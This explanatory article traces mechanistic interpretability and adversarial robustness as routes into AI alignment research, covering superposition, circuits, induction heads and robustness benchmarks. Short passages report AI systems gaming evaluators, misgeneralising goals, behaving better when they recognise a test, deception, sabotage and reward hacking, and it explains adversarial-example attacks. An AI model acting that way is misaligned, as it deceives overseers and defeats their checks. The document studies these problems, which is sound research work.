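# Mechanistic interpretability as a recruitment route into alignment research

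## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what counts as recruiting for alignment

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal weights and activations. Nobody writes the detailed rules a network follows. Engineers supply data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The result often works well without anyone being able to say how. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the name to Chris Olah, whose team at the AI company OpenAI first used it publicly in 2020.

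The field grew quickly after that and became one of the main ways for physicists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and machine-learning academics to enter AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that interpretability had grown in about five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Many of them joined because they hoped that understanding advanced AI would make it less dangerous. It is harder to judge whether their joining reduced the danger than whether their research was good.

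### Alignment and catastrophic risk

An AI system is aligned with a person or organisation if it pursues the objectives they intend. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Aligning these more capable systems is the hard part, because a developer can check a model's arithmetic but may have no good way to check a plan that exceeds their own skill.

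The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had looked identical during training, so observing the agent's behaviour there could not have shown which goal it had learned. Cases like this are a large part of the appeal of examining a system's internals.

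Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that developers might also keep control of an unaligned one through sufficient safety measures. A newcomer to AI safety could therefore work on areas other than interpretability, such as these control measures or tests for dangerous capabilities.

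Catastrophic risk means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree widely about how large it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues place a generation behind the frontier.

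### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Software first splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into the probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

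A layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then brings over a weighted mixture of the information stored at those positions. Neurons are simple units that process each position separately.

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from those weights and a particular prompt, so they change with the input. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that "black box" is the wrong phrase for a model because researchers can see all of these numbers, but "we just don't know what any of it means." Researchers can also change any number and run the model again, which nobody can do with a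 living brain.

### What interpretability researchers look for

The basic object is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. If a layer produces a list of n numbers, the list is a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature's presence shifts that point in a particular direction. Early work on image models found neurons that responded to curves, and others that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump.

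*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, explains that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if any one input contains only a few of them.

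Bereska and Gavves illustrate superposition with a toy model from 2022. It takes a list x of features, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and rebuilds the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W and b are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. As the features become sparser, meaning each is absent more often, the model fits more of them into the same h. The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but not how far large language models rely on it. Later interest in sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate the overlapping features, began with that problem.

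A network's features need not match human concepts. Bereska and Gavves mention one possible explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The model may be responding to patterns that are meaningful to it but that people cannot see.

A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, language models tend to predict "B" after the text "ABABA". Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate an explanation of this behaviour in which some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others, working with them, attend to the token after it. Researchers often test such claims with activation patching. They run the model on two different prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the patched component plays a causal part in the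 behaviour.

Linear probes take less work but give weaker evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a user's request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but determining whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

### Two uses of the word "mechanistic"

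Some interpretability researchers study only how outputs vary with inputs, and others calculate which parts of an input, such as pixels in an image, most influenced the result. Olah used the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from the pixel-based methods, which were losing credibility at the time. The word has since acquired several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort them into technical and cultural ones in a paper about this confusion.

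"Mechanistic" can mean research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, or, more loosely, any research that describes a model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires an explanation to concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that could turn out false. A probe alone fails this test because it finds only a correlation. The account of "ABABA" would also have trouble passing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a similar demand for a complete causal path would exclude most of the field's early work, since the two sets of heads do not explain how the model recognises a repeating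 pattern to begin with.

In the cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever work comes out of a particular community, which formed around Olah's research and online alignment forums, separately from the older study of language models within natural language processing. This can lead to odd classifications. For example, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic in a popular 2022 guide, but classified the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. As the label later attracted students and grant money, researchers from the older field adopted it too, and some people now use it for all interpretability research.

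The loose technical sense is the practical one for studying recruitment, because it covers what newcomers did whether or not they proved causation. The cultural sense matters when counting people in the field. A linguist who had studied language models since 2017 and began to write "mechanistic" in paper titles in 2024 adds to the field's apparent size but not to the number of people who entered AI safety. Counts of papers or workshop attendance are therefore something like an upper limit on recruitment.

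### What a recruitment route has to do

A recruitment route is a research subject through which people who were not working on AI safety come to work on it. It can reduce catastrophic risk only if some of them are counterfactual entrants, people who would not have worked on AI safety without it. Those entrants must also stay in AI safety and do work, in interpretability or another area of the field, that is relevant to the risk.

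It is fairly clear that interpretability drew people in. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe newcomers from outside natural language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether. But they add that these people were often drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk, which deeper understanding could reduce. Someone already persuaded by that argument might well have gone into another area of safety without interpretability. Interpretability more clearly makes the difference for a physicist who cares little about AI risk, likes the puzzle of taking a network apart, and picks up the concern from colleagues. That physicist is probably also more likely to leave for another puzzle, which would make the people who enter alignment because of interpretability the hardest to keep.

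If the work must bear on risk, it needs a theory of impact, a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda offers one for a company that has just trained a powerful model. Before release, interpretability could help test the model, for example by detecting whether it recognizes a situation as a test and behaves better for that reason. After release, probes that take little compute could monitor for signs of sabotage or deception. If something alarming happened, researchers could look inside the model to learn whether it had a harmful aim or was merely confused. Nanda puts more weight, however, on the simpler idea that people who understand a dangerous thing are probably safer than people who do not. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't help much in deciding where a newcomer should go, because it doesn't establish how much safer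 they are, or how much the same person could have achieved in control or capability testing.

### A simple account of gain and loss

A little arithmetic shows how these conditions interact. The numbers below are made up for illustration and are not estimates of anything.

Let N be the number of people who enter through interpretability. Let c be the share of them who are counterfactual entrants, and s the share of those counterfactual entrants who stay in work relevant to catastrophic risk. Let v be the value of an interpretability researcher's work relative to other safety work, so that a person doing other safety work counts as 1. Each counterfactual entrant who stays adds v, because without the route that person would have added nothing to safety. Everyone else would have done other safety work worth 1 and now does work worth v, a loss of 1 − v each. Hence:

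Net gain = N[c·s·v − (1 − c)(1 − v)]

With 100 entrants, c = 0.4, s = 0.5 and v = 0.7, forty entrants are counterfactual and twenty of those stay, contributing 0.7 each for a total of 14. The other sixty each lose 0.3, for a total of 18. The net effect is −4, so safety research is slightly worse off than if this popular subject had never existed, even though it attracted a hundred people. If v is 0.9 instead, the gain is 18, the loss is 6, and the net effect is +12.

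| c | s | v | Gain from counterfactual entrants | Loss from people who changed subject | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 14 | 18 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18 | 6 | +12 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21 | 12 | +9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | +1 |

With c = 0.4 and s = 0.5, the break-even value of v is 0.75. If v is 1 or more, there is no loss, and only the size of the gain remains in question. Someone who believes interpretability is the most useful kind of safety research therefore has little reason to worry about whom it diverts.

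One assumption of the formula, which applies s only to the counterfactual entrants, is that the other sixty stay in safety research whichever subject they choose. If everyone instead leaves at the same rate on either path, s multiplies both terms and the net gain simplifies to N·s·(c + v − 1). The sign then depends only on whether c + v is greater than 1, and the first example gives +5 instead of −4.

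The sum also assumes that all entrants are equally able. The value v is an average over a person's whole time in safety, so someone who starts in interpretability and soon moves to other safety work has a v close to 1. A year of research counts the same whenever it happens, and the route gets no credit for bringing someone in sooner. The sum leaves out what mentors and funders spent, any influence the newcomers had on people already in the field, and the possibility that interpretability speeds up AI development. If that last effect were bad enough, v would be negative and every entrant would count as a net harm.

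Even so, the sign depends on c, s and v, and much of the history of interpretability as a way into alignment research is worth reading for evidence about them. In principle, c and s are facts about people's careers, namely what they would otherwise have done and where they work now. Estimating v requires judging research results and how they compare with results from the subjects the same people might have chosen instead.

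## Adversarial robustness, 2013 to 2021: the earlier entry field

Adversarial robustness brought mainstream machine-learning researchers into contact with AI safety before interpretability did. It is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs on adversarial examples, the deliberately altered inputs described above. The field had a surprising fact to explain, a well-defined mathematical problem and a score to improve, and researchers could work on it without holding any view about catastrophic risk.

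### Why tiny changes fool a classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label of their choosing. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried, using changes that people could barely see. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". Random noise did much less harm. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, while far weaker deliberate changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

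In an early interpretability result from the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in a layer's activations looked as meaningful as single neurons, which suggested that researchers should look for meaning in the whole space of activations.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε increases the score most by adding ε to the values with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score increases by ε × m × n.

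Take a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Let every weight have size 0.1, and let the attacker change each value by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each value then contributes 0.0314 × 0.1, or about 0.003, and 3,072 of these add up to about 9.6. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift from −4.8 to +4.8 takes the probability of "cat" from under 1% to over 99%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by less than 0.2. (Values already near 0 or 1 have less room to move, so the shift in a real image would be a little smaller.)

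Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network with such images included, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped.

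### Threat models and adversarial training

To claim that a model is robust, a researcher has to specify a threat model, which describes what the attacker may do. It covers the attacker's goal (any mistake, or one particular mistake), knowledge (full access to the weights, or only the ability to submit inputs), and permitted changes to the input. In most papers, the attacker receives a random image from the test set and may shift every pixel value by up to ε.

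Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into one optimisation problem. If S is the set of allowed changes δ, L the model's error on an image x with true label y, and θ the weights, the aim is

min over θ of the average, across images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker searches for the worst allowed change, and in the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss small even under that change. In practice, they attacked each training image and trained on the attacked version, repeating this throughout training. This procedure is called adversarial training. Their attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of the kind Goodfellow used. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

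A low inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed attack works, but only if the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no other attack using the same gradient information would do much better. The results were good evidence for the conjecture but did not prove it.

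On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their best network got 87.3% of unaltered images right. With ε at 8/255, it got 56.1% right against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The same design with ordinary training got 95.2% of unaltered images right, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on those images by about eight points.

### Broken defences and a common scoreboard

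Those falling figures show why the field found robustness hard to measure. An attack may fail only because it is weak, so a robustness score is an upper limit on how robust a model really is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be weaker than reported. One sign of a faulty test was a defence that scored better against a more powerful attacker, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

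Researchers also competed directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants came from Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins, Baidu, Sony and Microsoft, and one came from Yale's physics department. Mądry's group published its networks and invited anyone to try to break them.

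*RobustBench* (2020) gave the field a shared leaderboard. It scored models with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein had assembled. Its organisers also invited outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, so that no model could top the leaderboard by resisting AutoAttack alone. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the conventional settings, in which the CIFAR-10 test uses all 10,000 test images with ε at 8/255, and the test on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, uses 5,000 images at 4/255.

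Some researchers thought this made the attacker too strong. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. That is a fair point if the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that Carlini and Wagner broke many such detectors by designing attacks that took them into account.

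Progress since then has been slow, and the problem remains open. The CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify between 27% and 64% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the ImageNet models between 26% and 64% at 4/255. Adversarially trained models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design. Mądry's 45.8% from 2017 was measured under a different attack, so it is only roughly comparable to these figures.

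### Common ground with mainstream machine learning

In 2016 many AI researchers did not want to discuss long-term risk. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recalled watching that summer's White House symposia on AI and often hearing researchers insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to get around this resistance in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The group, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. They illustrated their problems with an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or shut off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that it was essential to ground such concerns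 "in real machine learning research".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, one of its five problems, rather than as a separate problem. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. If the reward is itself a learned model, such as one that judges whether a room is clean, an agent searching for high reward may find inputs that fool that model. The paper lists security and transparency, the nearest headings to robustness and interpretability, as related topics.

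Even so, robustness fitted the strategy well. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), whose authors included John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt from the 2016 paper, moved robustness to first among four problem areas, ahead of monitoring and alignment.

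Safety researchers could point to adversarial examples as a failure that no mainstream colleague disputed, and mainstream researchers could publish on them without accepting any claim about superintelligence. But someone could also work on robustness for years without having to consider the argument about catastrophic risk.

### The objection that the threat model matched no real danger

Gilmer and colleagues tested the field's security claims by looking for a real system in which an attacker would need an alteration that nobody could notice. They found none. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works reliably and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Malware writers likewise have no reason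 to limit themselves to small changes to a random existing program.

Gilmer and colleagues added that the standard defences could make models easier to attack. The simplest attack is to submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. By Mądry's own figures, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so this attack would succeed more than twice as often. They also tested Mądry's model for handwritten digits, the best defence then known under the standard rules. When they changed only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable, its accuracy dropped to zero. Another attack, drawing a random line across the image, typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

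Ian Goodfellow co-authored both this critique and the 2014 paper. He had meant the small-pixel rule as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones, but Gilmer and colleagues reported that this had not happened. The best methods optimised the metric itself, and models that resisted one kind of change did not seem to resist others. The group concluded that anyone still working under the standard rules should give a reason other than security.

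Goodfellow disagreed with part of this, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that a random test set is not a realistic setting either, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models. His gradient method produces such errors. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might prove useful later.

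Others defended research on adversarial examples without claiming that anyone would use them to attack a stop sign. Catherine Olsson, in a post quoted in inks' *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), called them a proof of concept. A system that is safe only if its classifier never makes an obvious mistake isn't safe, whether or not an attacker exists. Another response was to remove the limit on how much an attacker's image could differ from a real one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous image, and a defence won only if it made no confident mistakes.

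The reply with most bearing on catastrophic risk came later, in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It noted that game-playing systems stronger than any human had turned out to be highly vulnerable to attack, as had large language models, although safety researchers had often expected robustness to improve by itself as systems became more capable. FAR.AI argued that this vulnerability would make many alignment proposals fail. This is a strong argument for working on robustness, but it does little to show that the earlier papers on pixels were useful to safety. That depends on the carry-over that Gilmer and colleagues had looked for and not found.

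### Did it bring people into safety?

The clearest public evidence is a series of three-year grants for robustness research that Open Philanthropy recommended around 2021. Open Philanthropy counts risk from advanced AI among its focus areas, and it described nearly all of the grants as funding robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Some are listed on the website of its partner foundation, Good Ventures.

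| Researcher | University | Grant | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
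| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Good Ventures |

These seven grants total about $3.8 million. They are weak evidence of recruitment, because at least five of the recipients had been working on robustness since 2017 or earlier. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras co-wrote the 2017 adversarial-training paper, Wagner helped to break the early defences, and Xie took part in the NIPS contest. The 2017 paper lists self-driving cars, face recognition and malware as motivations, and acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation and Google. The grants paid people to continue this work, and the purpose stated in them is the funder's, not necessarily the recipients'.

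Some of these people later took on work directly concerned with catastrophic risk. OpenAI chose Mądry in 2023 to lead its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models have dangerous capabilities, and Kolter joined its board's safety committee in 2024. At the University of Pennsylvania, George Pappas and Hamed Hassani run a project called *Robust Machine Learning*, which applies methods from adversarial machine learning to AI safety and lists existential risk among its challenges. It is unclear whether work on robustness caused these moves, since by 2023 language models had drawn many machine-learning professors towards safety whatever they had studied before.

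Steinhardt, by contrast, went from safety into robustness. He was writing about AI safety in 2016, and Open Philanthropy later reimbursed him and three colleagues $2,351 for computing costs on a robustness project. Nicholas Carlini did as much as anyone to expose weak defences, work in a field that safety researchers valued, but he still thought of himself as an outsider. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he spoke to an alignment audience as a "computer security person" and offered his own field as a warning.

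Counting papers doesn't help much, because keyword searches don't separate researchers by motive. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats robustness as one of its three areas and finds papers by searching for terms such as "adversarial inputs". A search like that would pick up the Yale physicist's contest entry along with work by people worried about human extinction. The word "mechanistic" has the same problem. Neither a grant page nor a list of publications shows how many of the entrants would not have entered alignment research otherwise.

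## Circuits and induction heads, 2018 to 2022: what drew physicists, neuroscientists and mathematicians

Unlike robustness research, mechanistic interpretability began without a score to improve. It offered newcomers a trained network that nobody had examined closely, and some methods for examining it. Chris Olah started trying to explain single neurons from their weights in 2018, and over the next four years he and his colleagues produced the results that attracted people from other sciences. They worked on image models at OpenAI, and then on language models at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

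### Reading an image model neuron by neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their project to the first use of microscopes in biology. The essay appeared in the online journal *Distill* as part of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles. In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) presented the series as a living document whose list of authors might grow. Readers could join the work through an open chat group.

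"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) claims that features are the basic units of a neural network, that weights connect them into circuits people can understand, and that the same features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and modelled them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

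Their best evidence concerned curve detectors, a family of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved edges at one angle, and together the family covers the full circle. To check this, the group adjusted the pixels of an image until a neuron responded strongly, which produced a picture of curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated the neuron most, drew artificial curves, and found that straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the next in the family became active.

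They then read the weights and found that a curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive along the path of the curve and negative for edges that run the opposite way. Finally, the group set all the weights by hand from their explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since a wrong one would be unlikely to produce working detectors. A later article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), is devoted to the wiring of these neurons.

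A visual neuroscientist would have recognised much of this. To make a tuning curve, neuroscientists record from a cell in an animal's visual system while rotating a line on a screen, then graph the cell's response at each angle. Olah and colleagues described tuning curves, natural images and synthetic images as "classic methods from visual neuroscience". Olah had presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience before the essay was published, and in it the group credits Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 over tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which seems to help it find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some neuroscientists in turn told the group that biologists might find similar cells in brains.

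The essay's acknowledgments list about a dozen people who gave this kind of help. This is good evidence that neuroscientists were interested, but commenting on a draft is a much smaller step than changing fields.

The claim that features recur across models had much less evidence. The group had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in four families of image model, and called this anecdotal. They also admitted that after thousands of hours of study they understood only a small part of a single network.

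A post on an online alignment forum recommended the essay *Zoom In* as a step towards a more scientific kind of machine learning that seeks understanding first. The essay therefore reached people who already worried about AI as well as people who liked its pictures.

### Three features in two dimensions

One circuit in the essay detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that its purpose was to save neurons.

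A small example shows why this can be useful. Suppose a network must store three features in two numbers, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The network assigns each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. It stores an input by adding up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with 0, as a ReLU does.

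If only the first feature is present, it reads 1. The other two read −0.5 each, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The ReLU turns both into 0, so the network recovers the input perfectly. If two features are present, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is too low, and the absent one reads −1, which becomes 0. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and everything reads 0.

Now let each feature be present 5% of the time, independently of the others.

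| Features present | Readings after the ReLU | Squared error | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 85.7% |
| One | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.71% |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.01% |

Two or more features coincide about 0.7% of the time, so the average squared error with superposition is only about 0.004. If the network instead gave two features a number each and dropped the third, the best it could do for the third would be to output 0.05 every time. The average squared error would then be 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, about twelve times as large.

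The advantage of overlap shrinks as features become more common. If p is the probability that a feature is present, the overlapping arrangement has an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, and dropping a feature has an error of p(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3. Above that, dropping a feature gives the lower error, and the best solution jumps from a triangle to a right angle.

Physicists are used to studying a system with two or three parts by changing one quantity and looking for the point where the behaviour changes abruptly. Anthropic's 2022 toy model, described earlier, is a neural network that can be studied in this way. It needs very little computing power, and a newcomer can check much of it with pencil and paper.

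Neuroscientists were also familiar with the problem of undoing the overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces sparse autoencoders back to sparse coding, which describes each input with a few active elements from a large dictionary. Its examples include 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen, whom *Zoom In* thanks, and David Field.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

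Six people wrote *Zoom In*, and only Olah also co-wrote the Anthropic paper that made induction heads well known. Nick Cammarata, another of the six, stayed at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Olah worked with a new group that included Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. Their first paper on language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), gave a nearly complete account of very small transformers, with one or two layers of attention heads and no neurons. Their most important finding was the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

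In the earlier example, A B A B A, two attention heads in different layers work together to predict the sixth token.

In the earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 2, which holds B, now also contains the information that A came before B.

In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key computed from each earlier position. The better the match, the more the head attends to that position. The current token is A, so the query matches keys from positions that come right after an A. Those are positions 2 and 4, and the head gives them nearly all its attention weight.

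Both positions hold B. The head copies this forward and raises the probability that the next token is B.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Record of the token before | none | A | B | A | B |
| Matches the query from position 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The process needs two layers because a head computes each key from a single position. Without the earlier head, position 2 would contain no information that A was at position 1.

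The rule works whatever A and B are. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda used his own name as the example. "Nanda" is unlikely after "Neel" in general, but a very good guess in a text that has already put the two together five times. Models can even continue repeated strings of random tokens, which look nothing like their training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, given a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely.

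### Melting ice and lesions

Language models predict later words in a text better than early ones because they have more context to use. This is a broad form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference between a model's error at the 500th token and at the 50th, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers.

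The researchers expected in-context learning to improve gradually, but it improved abruptly. They measured it as the difference between a model's prediction error near the start of a text and its error late in the text. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm units of the error) until the model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall error curve had its only visible bump then. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

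Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change and compared it to ice melting. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's goals, Olah (2023) extended the comparison to physics by distinguishing sciences that study a subject in bulk, such as statistical physics, from those that study its smallest parts, such as particle physics. The ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses, and predicting that failure takes a finer-grained theory. Machine learning also has bulk laws, called scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models grow. Olah thought induction heads probably explained a previously unexplained bump in the original scaling-law graphs, at the point where models go from one layer to two. This was one small success, but physicists value explanations of this kind.

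To support their claim that induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues used methods closer to neuroscience. They compared their approach to following a brain as it develops, studying patients with an injury to one part of the brain, or interfering with the brains of animals. Their closest equivalent of a lesion was to remove one attention head at a time from a trained model and run it again, which they did more than 50,000 times. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the in-context learning.

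They also changed the design so that a single layer would be enough. In the changed models, a head could build its key at position j from a mixture of two positions, s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j−1), where s is learned in training and lies between 0 and 1. The key for position 2 could then reflect the A at position 1 without an earlier head. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had with the original design.

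The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no lesion results for their full-scale models, and only about 15 training snapshots for the large ones. They noted that something else could cause both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. For example, models might learn to pass information between layers at that point in training, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They called their case circumstantial and said they wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence.

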